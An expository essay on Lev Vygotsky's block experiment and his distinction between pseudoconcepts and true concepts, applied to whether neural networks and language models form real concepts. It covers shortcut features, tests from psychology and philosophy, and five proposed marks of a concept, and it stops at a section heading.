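# Do neural networks have real concepts or pseudoconcepts?

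## Vygotsky's account of how concepts form

Lev Vygotsky (1896–1934) was a Soviet psychologist who studied how children come to think in concepts. In one of his experiments, the experimenter shows a child a yellow triangular block and asks which other blocks have the same name, and the child picks out every triangle on the board. According to Vygotsky, the child may have done this without the idea of a triangle, by adding one block after another because each looked like the yellow one. He called such a grouping a pseudoconcept, meaning that it covers the same things as a concept but rests on a different basis. Neural networks, especially the large language models behind chatbots, also sort things much as people do and use people's words for the results. For instance, a model can pick out the dishonest statements in a pile of statements. It may do so on the same basis as a person, or on a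 different basis that mostly gives the same answers.

Vygotsky's fullest account of how concepts form is *An Experimental Study of Concept Development*, a chapter of his book *Thinking and Speech* (1934). A young colleague, Leonid Sakharov, did most of the work on the experiment behind it. He presented the method in a talk in January 1928 and died that May. Two other colleagues, Kotelova and Pashkovskaya, helped complete the studies. More than 300 children, adolescents and adults took part, along with several patients with disorders of intellect or speech.

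### The block experiment

Sakharov (1930), in *Methods for investigating concepts*, objected to the two existing ways of studying children's concepts. One was to ask for a definition, but a child who has memorised a definition can give the same answer as a child who has worked it out. The other was to test whether a child could single out a feature shared by several objects, such as a colour. Those tests hardly involved words, and Sakharov and Vygotsky thought that people form concepts using words.

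The German psychologist Narziss Ach had partly combined the two. His subjects handled 48 cardboard figures labelled with nonsense words, such as "Gazun" on the large heavy ones and "fal" on the small light ones. They first went through the figures repeatedly, lifting each one and reading its label aloud. Then Ach removed the labels and asked them to find all the Gazuns. Sakharov tried this procedure in 1927 on fifteen children and adolescents aged six to seventeen. He found that he couldn't observe what he wanted to, because any thinking his subjects did took place during the practice, which looked like a drill from the outside.

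So he and Vygotsky turned the procedure round. Their version works like this.

1. The experimenter sets out twenty to thirty wooden figures in no particular order on one field of a game board. They differ in colour (yellow, red, green, black or white), in shape, in height (short or tall) and in the size of their base (small or large). Each has a nonsense word on its underside, where the child cannot see it.
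2. The experimenter explains that these are the toys of children in a foreign country, turns over one figure, say a small, short, red box shape, and has the child read the word: "bat". Some of the other toys are also called "bat". If the child can find them all without looking underneath, there is a prize, such as a sweet or a pencil.
3. The child picks out some figures. The experimenter records the order and the time, and asks for the reasons.
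4. If the choice is wrong, the child turns over one more figure, which exposes the mistake. It may be a chosen figure with a different name, or a figure left behind that is also a "bat". A child who has taken all the box shapes, for instance, might discover a small, short, red, round "bat" still on the board.
5. The chosen figures go back, the newly named one stays in view, and the child tries again with one more example to go on. This continues until the child finds every "bat" and can say what the word means.

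The four words are "bat" (small and short), "dek" (small and tall), "rots" (large and short), and "mup" (large and tall). Their meanings don't depend on colour or shape, which children tend to try first.

Vygotsky called this the method of double stimulation because the child deals with two sets of things: the blocks, which are the object of the task, and the words, which are a possible means of solving it. The task stays the same throughout and only the number of words grows, so the experimenter can watch what the child does with each new one. A child may ignore a new word, treat it as a label for that one block, or use it to work out which features matter.

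### Heaps and complexes

The youngest children make what Vygotsky called heaps. A heap is a set of blocks with no objective link among them, held together only by the child's passing impression. Some heaps come from guessing, and others consist of blocks that happened to lie close together on the board. In a slightly later form, the child makes a more elaborate heap from single blocks taken from several earlier ones. When Towsey and Macdonald repeated the experiment in Johannesburg for *Wolves in Sheep's Clothing and Other Vygotskian Constructs* (2009), their three-year-olds ignored the words and built towers, a rainbow and the house of the Big Bad Wolf.

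The next stage is the complex. Its members have real links to one another, which is a considerable advance, but the links vary from one member to the next, whereas every member of a concept belongs for the same reason. Vygotsky compared a complex to a surname. One Smith belongs by birth and another by marriage, so whether someone is a Smith depends on how that particular person is connected to the family and can't be worked out from their characteristics.

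Vygotsky distinguished five types of complex. Most of his examples start with a yellow triangle as the sample block. In an *associative complex*, each added block resembles the sample in some way, but the added blocks need not resemble each other. For example, a child might add a yellow circle for its colour and a green triangle for its shape.

In a *collection*, the child makes a set of objects that differ in some respect, such as one block of each colour. Vygotsky thought this habit came from daily life, where a cup, saucer and spoon belong together because people use them together.

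In a *chain complex*, the child stops matching every block to the sample. The child starts with blocks that have corners, like the sample triangle. One of them happens to be blue, so the child adds other blue blocks, some of which are round, and then round blocks of any colour. The last block may share nothing with the first. Vygotsky considered the chain the purest form of complex because it has no centre, so each new block need only resemble the one before it.

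A *diffuse complex* also drifts, but because the feature itself becomes vague. The child puts a trapezoid with the triangle because of its sharp angles, then a square with the trapezoid, a hexagon with the square, and a circle with the hexagon. The child groups by shape throughout, but so loosely that eventually no shape is excluded. Colour can become vague in the same way, from yellow to green to blue to black.

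The fifth type is the *pseudoconcept*. Given the yellow triangle, the child selects all the triangles and nothing else. This is the wrong answer to the puzzle, since the words have nothing to do with shape. A person could have made the same grouping using the concept of a triangle, but the child made it by adding one similar-looking block after another. In Vygotsky's words, "Externally, we see a concept – internally a complex." The grouping is an associative complex whose links all happened to be based on shape.

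Two people can hand over the same blocks and still differ in what they would do next. In a complex, no feature outranks the others. The child chose each triangle for its shape, but has not set shape apart from colour and size as the deciding feature, and may start choosing by colour a moment later without noticing the change. Someone with the concept would count a blue triangle as a triangle and reject a yellow circle, whatever else they have in common with the sample.

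Vygotsky described the five types in pure form, as the experiment let him separate them, but warned that they are mixed in real life. He did not claim that children pass through them in a fixed order, each one ending as the next begins. He also thought that older forms of thinking survive under newer ones, like layers of rock in the earth's crust, and that adults often think in complexes.

### Potential and true concepts

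Vygotsky thought concepts develop from two roots, and complexes are only one of them. Complexes group objects together but are poor at separating out their features. A concept also needs abstraction, which here means singling out a feature and continuing to attend to it while everything else about the object changes.

The first clear form of this is the *potential concept*. The child groups blocks by one common feature, such as being tall, and keeps to it whatever their colour or shape. This too can look just like a concept from outside. Unlike in a pseudoconcept, the child privileges that feature over the others and does not drop it on noticing another resemblance. But Vygotsky did not think this required much intellect. Following the psychologist Karl Groos, he described the potential concept as close to a habit, an expectation that similar things will make a similar impression, and he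 cited experiments in which even chickens learned to respond to a form or a colour. Potential concepts therefore appear early in life, well before the pseudoconcept, and many never develop further.

A *true concept* arises when a person abstracts several features, joins them into a new whole, and regularly uses that whole to think about things. To solve the block puzzle, someone has to separate height and the size of the base from shape and colour, then combine height and base size under "bat". Vygotsky's main claim is that people do this by using the word to direct their attention to one feature and keep it there, to hold several features together, and finally to stand for the result. In a complex, the word only labels a set of objects, as a family name does.

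Vygotsky held that children reach this stage only in adolescence, and even then inconsistently. Some of his adolescent subjects sorted the blocks correctly but, when he asked what the word meant, just listed the blocks in front of them. Later psychologists have disputed both the age and how sharply the stages are divided.

### Why children's words hide their thinking

A child's complexes vary widely in the laboratory, but Vygotsky argued that in ordinary life nearly all of them are pseudoconcepts, because the child does not choose what words cover. Adults apply "dog" consistently to certain animals, and the child learns the word together with the set of things it applies to, which philosophers call its extension. Adults cannot pass on their way of thinking about that set. The child therefore still builds a complex, as children do at that age, but adult usage makes it cover the same things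 as the adult's concept.

Vygotsky borrowed an example from linguistics to show how two people can refer to the same thing but think of it differently. "The victor at Jena" and "the vanquished at Waterloo" both refer to Napoleon, and two people who each had a different one of these descriptions in mind could talk about him for a long time without misunderstanding each other. Similarly, a child and a parent talking about dogs understand each other well enough for all practical purposes, and neither has reason to suspect that they group dogs on different grounds.

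Vygotsky thought the resemblance between pseudoconcepts and real concepts helped children, because it lets them use concepts in conversation long before they can form them, and they develop real ones partly through that practice. But the resemblance can mislead psychologists. Several of his contemporaries had concluded from the fluent speech of three-year-olds that nothing fundamentally new happens to thinking in adolescence. Vygotsky replied that they had relied on outward similarity, like someone who mistakes a whale for a fish.

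Some of Vygotsky's evidence for how children group things on their own comes from their first words, before adult usage has had much effect. In a case he took from the psychologist Idelberger, a child of about eight months used "vau-vau" for a porcelain figure of a girl. Within the next six months, the same word was also used for a dog in the yard, a portrait of the child's grandparents, a toy horse, a wall clock, a fur boa, a shirt button and a bath thermometer. Several of these things are dogs or doll-like objects, and others are small and shiny like eyes, but no single feature is common to them all.

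The block experiment produces similar conditions in an older child. The child has never heard an adult use the word "bat", and so has to work out unaided what it applies to. Vygotsky therefore thought that only an experiment could reveal the child's own way of grouping things. He anticipated the objection that such an experiment shows what children would do if adults left them alone with the language, which adults never do. He answered that adult speech hides the child's own activity but doesn't end it, and that the same processes continue in a direction set by adult usage. This is plausible, but it is an inference, because children who form complexes with a word they met a few minutes ago may or may not still do so with "dog", which they have used for years.

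A second way to expose a pseudoconcept is to contradict it. The later version of the test uses the words "cev", "bik", "mur" and "lag". Suppose a participant has grouped all the triangles as "mur" blocks, and the experimenter turns one over to show a different name. Towsey and Macdonald describe two reactions. Someone who was testing the idea that "mur" means triangular sees that it has failed and takes the whole group apart. Someone with a pseudoconcept removes only the offending block and still maintains that the rest belong together because they are the same shape. One five-year-old in their study insisted that two round blocks must be "cev" because they were circles, even though only one of the five blocks already showing the name "cev" was a circle.

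In *When is a concept really a concept?*, Blunden (2009) traces this test, often credited to Vygotsky, to a 1942 work by Eugenia Hanfmann and Jacob Kasanin, who had adapted the block test in the United States. Blunden notes that it reached later readers through a translator's note in an English edition of Vygotsky. The test is a natural one to borrow, but Blunden doubts that giving up a refuted guess is enough to show a true concept.

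A correct final arrangement is even weaker evidence that a child has formed the concept. One of the Johannesburg eight-year-olds put all the blocks in the right four groups and seemed to have solved the puzzle. When asked about the groups, she described one as "big", the blocks in another as "almost the same size as each other", and those in each of the other two as "all the same size". When she tried to sort the blocks again, she could not reproduce the solution.

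Their study had sixty participants, ten in each of six age groups. Its results fit the general course Vygotsky described, though the case for a sudden change in adolescence is weaker than it first appears.

| Age group | Score, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 3 years | 16% |
| 5 years | 32% |
| 8 years | 47% |
| 11 years | 63% |
| 15 years | 89% |
| Adults (24 to 76) | 96% |

Towsey and Macdonald stress that the largest rise, of about 25 points, falls between eleven and fifteen, where Vygotsky had placed the change. This is also the widest age gap between successive groups of children. The rise is a little over 6 points per year, which is faster than between five and eleven but slower than between three and five. The groups were small, the children came from private schools in a wealthy part of the city, and the adults worked for a financial services company. One eleven-year-old found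 the full solution, after fourteen changes of approach. *Intellectual Development of Elementary Schoolchildren and Their Performance on the Vygotsky-Sakharov Method* describes a larger study, which tested 197 seven- and nine-year-olds using the Russian method. The two studies would be hard to compare directly, but the larger one reports only partial agreement with earlier results.

The Johannesburg participants also had to apply the four words to a set of glasses and a set of candles. The eight-year-olds earned 58% of the available points on this part of the test and the eleven-year-olds 68%. Towsey and Macdonald are wary of treating these scores as good evidence that the children had formed the concepts. Within each set, the objects had no distracting differences of colour or shape, so a child could do well by noticing size, without having to keep attending to it despite other differences.

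### Everyday and scientific concepts

Vygotsky drew a second distinction, which readers often confuse with the first. In the book's next chapter, *The Development of Scientific Concepts in Childhood*, he separates everyday concepts, which children pick up from experience, from scientific concepts, which they learn at school through definitions and as part of a system. "Scientific" here includes the social science that Soviet pupils studied.

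Vygotsky's example is a schoolchild who can state Archimedes' law better than they can say what a brother is. The child has known brothers for years but has never needed to define one. They learned Archimedes' law as a statement from a teacher and have yet to connect it with experience. Children use everyday concepts easily but cannot readily define them or reason with them on demand. They can use scientific concepts deliberately, but these may remain "verbalism", correct formulas with little experience behind them. Vygotsky supported the contrast with sentence-completion tests, run mainly by his collaborator Shif. He expected the two kinds of concept to grow towards each other as schooling went on.

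The distinction between everyday and scientific concepts concerns where a concept comes from and how it develops, while the distinction between complexes and true concepts concerns how a grouping holds together. Vygotsky blurs the two when he opens the chapter by equating scientific concepts with true ones. Yet he later says that a child who has just learned a scientific term has only begun to form the concept, and he harshly criticizes teaching that leaves pupils with only the word. A pupil who can recite Archimedes' law but can't do anything with it has met a scientific concept but does not yet have a true one. Blunden argues that true concepts need not be scientific either. He says some everyday concepts are true concepts, and he lists social, religious and literary concepts among the true ones.

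Both distinctions concern how concepts relate to one another. Vygotsky describes a child who easily learned the words "chair", "table", "cabinet", "couch" and "bookcase" but could not learn "furniture". The child could easily have learned a sixth word of the same kind, but "furniture" is more general and includes the other five. Similarly, a two-year-old may use "flower" and "rose" interchangeably, while an eight-year-old understands that roses are one kind of flower. Vygotsky held that no concept can exist outside a system of such relations, and he valued instruction in scientific concepts largely because it provides a system.

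### The parts of a neural network

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through many layers of simple arithmetic. Its *weights* are the numbers that determine how strongly each part of one layer affects each part of the next. A large language model has billions of weights. Training sets them, and they normally stay the same afterwards. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes at each layer while it processes an input, so they change from one input to the next.

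A *representation* is a pattern of activations that carries information about the input, such as whether a sentence is in French. If a layer has *d* activations, then any pattern in that layer is a point in a space of *d* dimensions, and *d* is often several thousand. A *direction* is a line in this space along which some property varies. Suppose that the list of numbers *h* is the pattern for one sentence, and that *v*, a list of the same length, marks the direction that goes with being in French. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a single number,

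*h · v* = *h*₁*v*₁ + *h*₂*v*₂ + … + *h*<sub>d</sub>*v*<sub>d</sub>,

and the larger it is, the further the sentence lies towards the French end. Researchers can record and even alter these numbers while the network runs. Vygotsky had to make do with what children picked up and what they said about it.

Language models train in two main phases. In *pretraining*, the model predicts each next word or piece of a word in an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuations more probable. No one supplies a list of features that make something a dog or a lie. The text shows only how people use the words, much as adult speech does for a child, although a child also sees dogs. Many current models train on images as well. In *post-training*, developers train the model further on a smaller,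 more selective set of example conversations, ratings of its answers by people or other models, and tasks with answers that a program can check. Here the model learns to follow instructions and to refuse requests that its developers consider harmful.

The *training distribution* is the range of inputs a network receives in training and how often it receives each kind. Suppose one rule sorts shapes by their number of sides and another by their overall resemblance to a typical triangle. If the rules agree on every input in the training distribution, a network makes the same errors whichever rule it follows, so those errors cannot push its weights from one rule towards the other. The network may still settle on one rule because it is easier to learn. To find out which, someone has to test the network on an input where the rules disagree, such as a triangle so long and thin that it looks like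 a line. Inputs unlike those in training are *out of distribution*. The word "bat" is out of distribution for a child who has only heard words that adults already use.

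## What would count as a real concept

The long, thin triangle is one case of a general problem. Let *f* and *g* be two rules that answer yes or no to any input, and let *T* be the set of training cases. If *f*(*x*) = *g*(*x*) for every *x* in *T*, only an input outside *T* where *f*(*x*) ≠ *g*(*x*) can tell the two rules apart. When *f* depends on one feature and *g* on another, such inputs occur only where one feature is present without the other. Adding more cases on which the rules agree doesn't help, however many there are. The masking argument is that when two features are always present or absent together, the learner's answers don't show which one it relies on.

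Most correlated features occur together in most cases, but not all. The accuracy of two rules can differ by no more than the share of cases where they give different answers, so if that share is small, the wrong rule still scores well.

Suppose "zum" means tall, and a learner sees 1,000 blocks, each tall or short and red or blue. Of the 500 tall blocks, 475 are red, and of the 500 short blocks, 475 are blue, so colour correctly predicts height for 95% of the blocks. A second set has 250 blocks of each combination of height and colour, so colour doesn't help predict height. Three ways of using "zum" would score as follows.

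| What the learner calls "zum" | Correct in the first set | Correct in the balanced set |
|---|---|---|
| Tall blocks | 100% | 100% |
| Red blocks | 95% | 50% |
| Blocks that are tall or red | 97.5% | 75% |

In the first set, the learner who goes by colour is wrong only about the 25 tall blue blocks and the 25 short red ones, and so looks like someone who knows the word but is sometimes careless. If an examiner draws 20 blocks at random from this set, there is a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the draw includes none of those 50 blocks and the learner gets full marks. In the balanced set, the same learner does no better than random guessing.

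The learner who goes by colour has abstracted a single feature and uses it consistently, but it is the wrong feature. Machine-learning researchers call such a feature a shortcut. The learner who accepts anything tall or red is closer to Vygotsky's associative complex, since one block is included for its height and another for its colour. A network could have either fault and still score highly on the first set.

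The first set contains 50 blocks that break the colour rule. Training would correct a network on each of them, which might make it switch to the height rule. But a large network could instead keep the colour rule and memorise the 50 exceptions. It would then score 100% on the training blocks and about 50% on new, balanced ones.

Balancing the colours doesn't rule out other features the learner could be using. If the tall blocks are the heavy ones in both sets, a learner who goes by weight instead of height passes both tests. Experimenters can separate only the features they have thought of, so a failed test is stronger evidence against a concept than a passed test is for one.

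### Word use learned from text

A language model learns "dishonest" from how people use the word in text. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025), a philosophical review of research on what happens inside these models, explains that a model learns only the distinctions that help it predict the next word. For example, it learns to distinguish the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge because doing so improves its predictions.

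Roughly, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes is false and makes in order to deceive. Most lies are also false, so a model that used falsehood as its test for lying would agree with people about most lies. But it would count honest mistakes as lies and miss lies that happened to be true.

Such cases are less common than ordinary lies, but people write about them in novels, court judgments and philosophy papers. This gives a model an advantage over a child. If two rules disagree about one case in a thousand and the training text contains a million relevant cases, the model receives about a thousand corrections. But a researcher who tests the model on a famous puzzle case from the literature may only find out whether it remembers the published answer.

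Human approval also can't show whether a model has a real concept or a pseudoconcept. The people who rate a model's answers in post-training see the answers but not the basis for them, like a parent talking with a child about dogs.

Asking for a definition can sometimes distinguish a concept from a pseudoconcept. Towsey and Macdonald repeat Vygotsky's example of a child explaining the word "reasonable": "Reasonable means when I am hot and don't stand in a draft." This child could probably use the word acceptably at home. Sakharov's objection to definitions applies more strongly to language models than to children because a model's training text includes dictionaries. A good definition from a model is therefore weak evidence unless the model also uses the word consistently with that definition.

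### Whether people meet the standard

A test for concepts is useless if competent adults fail it, but adults do well on the blocks test. Towsey and Macdonald saw no sign of pseudoconceptual reasoning in any of their ten adults. Each adult considered how a move would affect all four groups, and those who put leftover blocks into an unsuitable group were uncomfortable about it. Four of the ten fifteen-year-olds also considered the whole set at every move. Four more noticed exceptions but tolerated them, and the other two seemed not to consider the whole set.

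The results on whether definitions match use are less clear-cut. In the test with the glasses and candles, participants also had to describe what the blocks with each name had in common. Each age group could earn up to 80 points for each part.

| Age group | Describing the blocks | Applying the words to glasses and candles |
|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 43 | 50 |
| 11 years | 63 | 45 |
| 15 years | 74 | 70 |
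| Adults | 80 | 60 |

The adults described the blocks perfectly but earned only three quarters of the points for applying the words. The eight-year-olds did slightly better at applying the words than at describing the blocks. With ten people in each group, some of this may be chance, but the results suggest that we shouldn't expect a model's definitions and its use of words to agree perfectly, because adults' don't either.

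The block puzzle also suits Vygotsky's standard unusually well because every word in it has a short, exact definition, which many everyday words lack. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein pointed out that board games, ball games and card games have no single feature in common that makes them all games. They resemble one another in overlapping ways, as members of a family do. In the 1970s, the psychologist Eleanor Rosch and her colleagues found experimental support for this idea by asking people to list the properties of items in categories such as fruit, furniture and vehicles. People listed few properties that every member of a category had and that could define the category. People rated an item as a better example of its category the more properties it shared with the other members.

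A category held together by family resemblance is close to what Vygotsky called a complex, which he also compared to a family. If a true concept needs one abstracted reason for including every member, most adults have no true concept of furniture. Vygotsky could have accepted this, since he thought adults often think in complexes. But it would be odd to call a network's category of furniture a pseudoconcept for having the same structure as people's.

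People don't always agree on which things belong to a category. In *Natural categories* (1978), thirty college students judged whether each of 540 items belonged to a given category, then repeated the task in a second session. They were consistent about clear cases, such as whether a chair or a cucumber is furniture. On intermediate cases, such as whether bookends are furniture, they disagreed with one another and often with their own earlier answers. Inconsistent answers from a model are therefore more worrying for chairs than for bookends, where people are inconsistent too.

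Graded judgments are poor evidence about a concept's structure. In *What some concepts might not be*, Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman (1983) repeated one of Rosch's rating experiments with categories such as fruit and sport, and added categories with clear definitions, including odd numbers and even numbers. People gave these graded ratings too, judging some odd numbers to be better examples than others, even though all odd numbers meet the definition equally. They could presumably have applied the definition when needed, so someone can have both a definition and a sense of what is typical. A network that responds more strongly to typical members may also have both. It should be tested on whether it can ignore typicality when a question calls for the definition.

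The philosopher Jerry Fodor criticized the block experiment in 1972. Participants solve its puzzle by combining visible features, such as "small" and "short" for a "bat". Fodor argued that many ordinary concepts don't work like this. Something is tableware because people use it for eating, and "used for eating" is no closer to a visible feature than "tableware" is. In *L. S. Vygotsky: Journey to the West*, Mikhailov (2023) finds this critique partly right. He agrees that combining features is a useful skill but not one specific to forming concepts.

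Fodor also doubted that sharing an extension explains how children and adults understand each other. There are no witches, so "witch" has an empty extension, but a child can still understand that witches fly on broomsticks. The evidence that two people mean the same thing by "witch" has to come from what they say and infer about witches.

Fodor proposed that children already carry out very powerful computations, for example when they recognise faces or learn grammar, but only in certain areas, and that these abilities extend to more areas as they grow up. Mikhailov objects that Fodor gives almost no argument for preferring this account and doesn't explain what drives the extension. Vygotsky's former colleagues Leontiev and Luria (1972) replied to Fodor in *Some notes concerning Dr. Fodor's 'Reflections on L.S. Vygotsky's Thought and language'*. If Fodor was right, a person can think conceptually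 about one subject and not about another. The same could be true of a language model, which is a reason to examine its categories one at a time.

Blunden quotes a different objection from Vasily Davydov, a later Soviet psychologist. Davydov argued that, on Vygotsky's own account, pseudoconcepts and concepts are generalizations of the same type, even though different mental operations produce them. He concluded that the method had failed to reveal what is distinctive about real concepts.

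Blunden thinks this is right about the experiment, though perhaps unfair to Vygotsky. Someone can solve the block puzzle just by picking out visible features, remembering them and combining them. But nobody could arrive at the concept of a moon by listing what moons look like, because it covers the light in the sky on a romantic evening, the body that moves the tides, and the satellites of distant planets. In Blunden's view, the solution to the puzzle could become a concept only if the person then used it to solve problems that matter to a community.

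Taken strictly, this would rule out any laboratory test for concepts, in people as well as in networks. Researchers can test a weaker version, that a concept should be useful outside the sorting task in which the learner acquired it.

### Whether a network could have concepts at all

Some arguments, including one of Vygotsky's, would settle the matter without a test. The American psychologist Edward Thorndike held that a higher intellect differs from a lower one only in having more connections of the same ordinary kind. Vygotsky disagreed. In *An Experimental Study of Concept Development*, he cited Ach's finding that associations between words and objects, however many and strong, are not enough to form a concept, and that the person must also face a problem that only a concept can solve. Vygotsky thought that even this was not enough, because young children often understand the goal as well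 as adults do but still approach it differently. In his view, they lack the ability to use words to direct their own thinking.

A neural network looks like Thorndike's idea carried out on an enormous scale, since training strengthens and weakens connections. If Vygotsky was right, a larger network might form more elaborate complexes but would never form a concept. Ach's experiments don't establish this, because they show only that drilling people on pairs of words and objects doesn't reliably give them a concept. A system made of connections might still have one, and a brain is also made of connected cells. Vygotsky's point about goals does apply to neural networks. Beckmann and Queloz likewise warn that knowing a model was trained to predict the next word tells us little about how it does so.

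Wallis (2026), in *LLMs and the ZPD*, takes a position closer to Vygotsky's. (The ZPD, or zone of proximal development, is Vygotsky's term for what a child can do with help but not yet alone.) Wallis argues that language models complete *practices*, meaning familiar sequences of activity, and do not represent the things involved. For example, a model that plays chess through text receives a record such as "1. e4 e5 2. Nf3 Nc6", in which "N" stands for a knight. Wallis says that this is a list of moves, and that nothing in a symbol like "Nf3" identifies a particular piece. (Wallis mistakes the two knights in this example for one knight at different times, but they belong to opposite players.) A model trained on huge numbers of games could continue the list well without representing the board.

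An argument about what a model receives as input doesn't settle the disagreement, which is about what the model computes. Keeping track of the pieces would help a model predict the next move in a board game, so training might well produce some internal record of the board. Researchers can look for that record in the model's activations.

Wallis also draws on a conversation that Vygotsky's colleagues had with an illiterate peasant from a remote village. They showed him a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, and asked which of them could share a name. When they suggested that the first three were alike, he said the log belonged with them. They pointed out that the others were tools, and he replied that even with tools you need wood, or you can't build anything. Wallis concludes that he thought in terms of work to be done, not kinds of thing. But he used the word "tools" correctly in his reply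 and didn't count the log as one. He may have had the category but found it more useful to group things by task. A model's choice of grouping is ambiguous in the same way, unless the instructions make clear which kind of grouping the researcher wants.

A second paper, Wallis's *Communication, Vocalisation, and Language* (2026), distinguishes *detecting* something from *recognising* it. A device with a light sensor might switch on a lamp when Venus, the first "star" of the evening, appears, but it only reacts to light. Recognising Venus means connecting the light with an object in a model of the world. Similarly, a child might learn to fetch the right kind of stone when a builder shouts "slab!" without yet thinking of slabs as a kind of thing. Researchers can test for this difference, because someone who recognises Venus can work out that the bright "star" before dawn may be the same object,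 which the device cannot do.

Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) argue in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors* that vectors can, at least in principle, support everything people do with concepts. A vector is a list of numbers, such as the activations in one layer of a network. Distances between vectors can reproduce judgments of typicality, with "robin" lying closer to "bird" than "penguin" does. A model can also generate a definition from the same vectors, so graded judgments and definitions need not come from separate systems.

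They answer the worry that numbers have no meaning by comparing them with fractions in a computer. A computer that handles only whole numbers can store the fraction *a*/*b* as the pair (*a*, *b*) and add two fractions with the rule

(*a*, *b*) + (*c*, *d*) = (*ad* + *cb*, *bd*).

If pairs of numbers stand for fractions, (1, 2) + (1, 3) should give (5, 6), because a half plus a third is five sixths. The 1 in (1, 2) is a numerator only because of how the rule for adding pairs uses it. According to the philosophical view called conceptual role semantics, a concept likewise gets its meaning from its relations to other concepts and from what the system does with it. On this view, "postage stamp" gets its meaning from its connections with letters, payment and delivery.

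Vectors can also store who did what. Suppose Virginia is the vector (1, −1, 1, 1) and George Washington is (−1, −1, 1, −1). Multiplying them entry by entry gives (−1, 1, 1, −1), which can stand for the fact that Washington was born in Virginia. Dividing that result by the Washington vector, again entry by entry, gives back Virginia, (1, −1, 1, 1). With vectors of thousands of random entries, a system can add many such facts into one vector and still recover each of them approximately, because the unwanted facts contribute only noise.

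This shows that a list of numbers isn't too simple to be a concept, but it doesn't show that a trained language model uses its numbers this way. Piantadosi and colleagues leave open whether models learn to encode conceptual roles, and in 2024 they noted that even the most advanced models could fail badly at an easy task and do well on a slight variation of it.

The birthplace example also illustrates a requirement that philosophers often place on concepts, which Gareth Evans called the Generality Constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). If someone can think that *a* is *F*, and has the idea of being *G*, they must also be able to think that *a* is *G*. For example, someone who can think that Anna is tall and that Ben is honest must also be able to think that Anna is honest and that Ben is tall. Evans made an exception for combinations that make no sense, such as a person being a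 prime number. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later used a similar requirement, systematicity, to argue against neural networks as models of the mind. The constraint fits well with Vygotsky's view that concepts exist only within a system. If a learner could apply "tall" only to wooden blocks, we could reasonably doubt that they had the concept of being tall.

Evans's constraint leaves open how a system must meet it. Beckmann and Queloz look at the mechanisms and distinguish three grades of understanding, rather than treating understanding as all or nothing. At the lowest grade, a model has a single internal representation that responds to many different appearances of one thing, such as photographs of the Golden Gate Bridge and descriptions of it in several languages. At the next, it links such representations to represent facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. At the highest,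 it has a compact principle that replaces a large number of memorised facts. All three can exist in one model alongside memorised passages and crude rules of thumb, so Beckmann and Queloz ask which mechanism the model uses for a particular task.

Even for the lowest grade, a representation of the Golden Gate Bridge should be specific, meaning it responds most strongly only to that bridge and not to bridges or landmarks in general. It should also have a causal role, so that changing it changes what the model says about the bridge.

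Vygotsky would have wanted more than specificity and a causal role. Beckmann and Queloz mention a representation of transit infrastructure that responds to trains, ferries, tunnels, bridges and even wormholes. All of these may activate it because they get people from one place to another. Or trains may activate it because of one set of associations and wormholes because of another, like the Smiths in Vygotsky's comparison. A representation of either kind could have both specificity and a causal role.

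It is also hard to say when a model has made a mistake. One answer, which Beckmann and Queloz report sympathetically, is that training gives internal states their functions, much as natural selection gives the heart the function of pumping blood. A state whose function is to represent triangles is in error if it activates for a square. But if every triangle in training also looked like a typical triangle, training selected the state equally for responding to triangles and for responding to that look. The masking argument therefore applies to the function too, and we can't determine from the training history whether a long, thin triangle should activate the state.

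*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state to represent a feature. The state carries information about the feature, and the system can exploit that information. Exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly in relation to the feature, meaning that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour. Finally, the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces the behaviour.

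The first condition is easy to meet by accident. Yetman measures information with the formula

*I*(*X*, *Y*) = *H*(*X*) − *H*(*X* | *Y*),

where *H*(*X*) is the uncertainty about *X*, and *H*(*X* | *Y*) is the uncertainty that remains once we know *Y*. In the first set of "zum" blocks, the uncertainty about a block's height is 1 bit, the same as for a coin toss. Knowing its colour leaves 0.29 bits. A state that responds only to colour therefore carries 0.71 bits of information about height, although it represents nothing of the kind. In the balanced set it carries none.

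The remaining conditions concern use. Yetman compares a representation to a street map of Toronto. The map also carries information about which ink the printer had available, but someone navigating with it doesn't use that information, so for them the map represents the streets and not the ink. Yetman leaves open whether representations in this sense are concepts.

### Five marks of a concept

Together, these positions suggest five marks of a real concept, but none supplies a single test that would separate concepts from pseudoconcepts. A category may have some of the marks and lack others. Even marks that usually occur together in people may not do so in a language model, so it is risky to infer one from another. The talk *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026) argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system. Where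 possible, it is fair to compare models with people on the same test, since people also have borderline cases and sometimes misapply words they can define.

1. Membership survives the separation of correlated features. The learner still applies "zum" to tall blocks when they are blue, and withholds it from short blocks when they are red. This is the most direct answer to the masking argument, but it covers only the features that the experimenter separates.

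2. One basis serves all members. The learner does not admit one block for its height and the next for its colour. For a category like furniture, which may have no defining feature, it is enough that the learner weighs the same considerations in the same way from one item to the next.

3. Definition and use agree. The learner can say what the word means and then apply it accordingly, including to things that look nothing like the original examples. Neither a recited definition nor a correct sorting is enough without the other.

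4. The concept combines freely. Someone who understands "tall" and "honest" can use each of them with new subjects, and can understand combinations they have never met. This is Evans's requirement, and it also covers the weaker version of Blunden's demand that a concept be of use outside the task in which it arose.

5. The representation drives behaviour. Something inside the system carries the information about membership, and the system relies on it when it uses the word. If researchers alter that representation, the system's answers should change in the way its supposed meaning predicts, and unrelated answers should stay much as they were.

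## Psychologists' concept tests given to networks

One way to look for these marks in a network is to give it the tests psychologists give to people, so that its answers and mistakes can be compared with theirs. The tests usually need some adapting, since a child in the block experiment sees and moves wooden figures, while a language model typically reads a description of them.

### Early uses of Vygotsky's ideas

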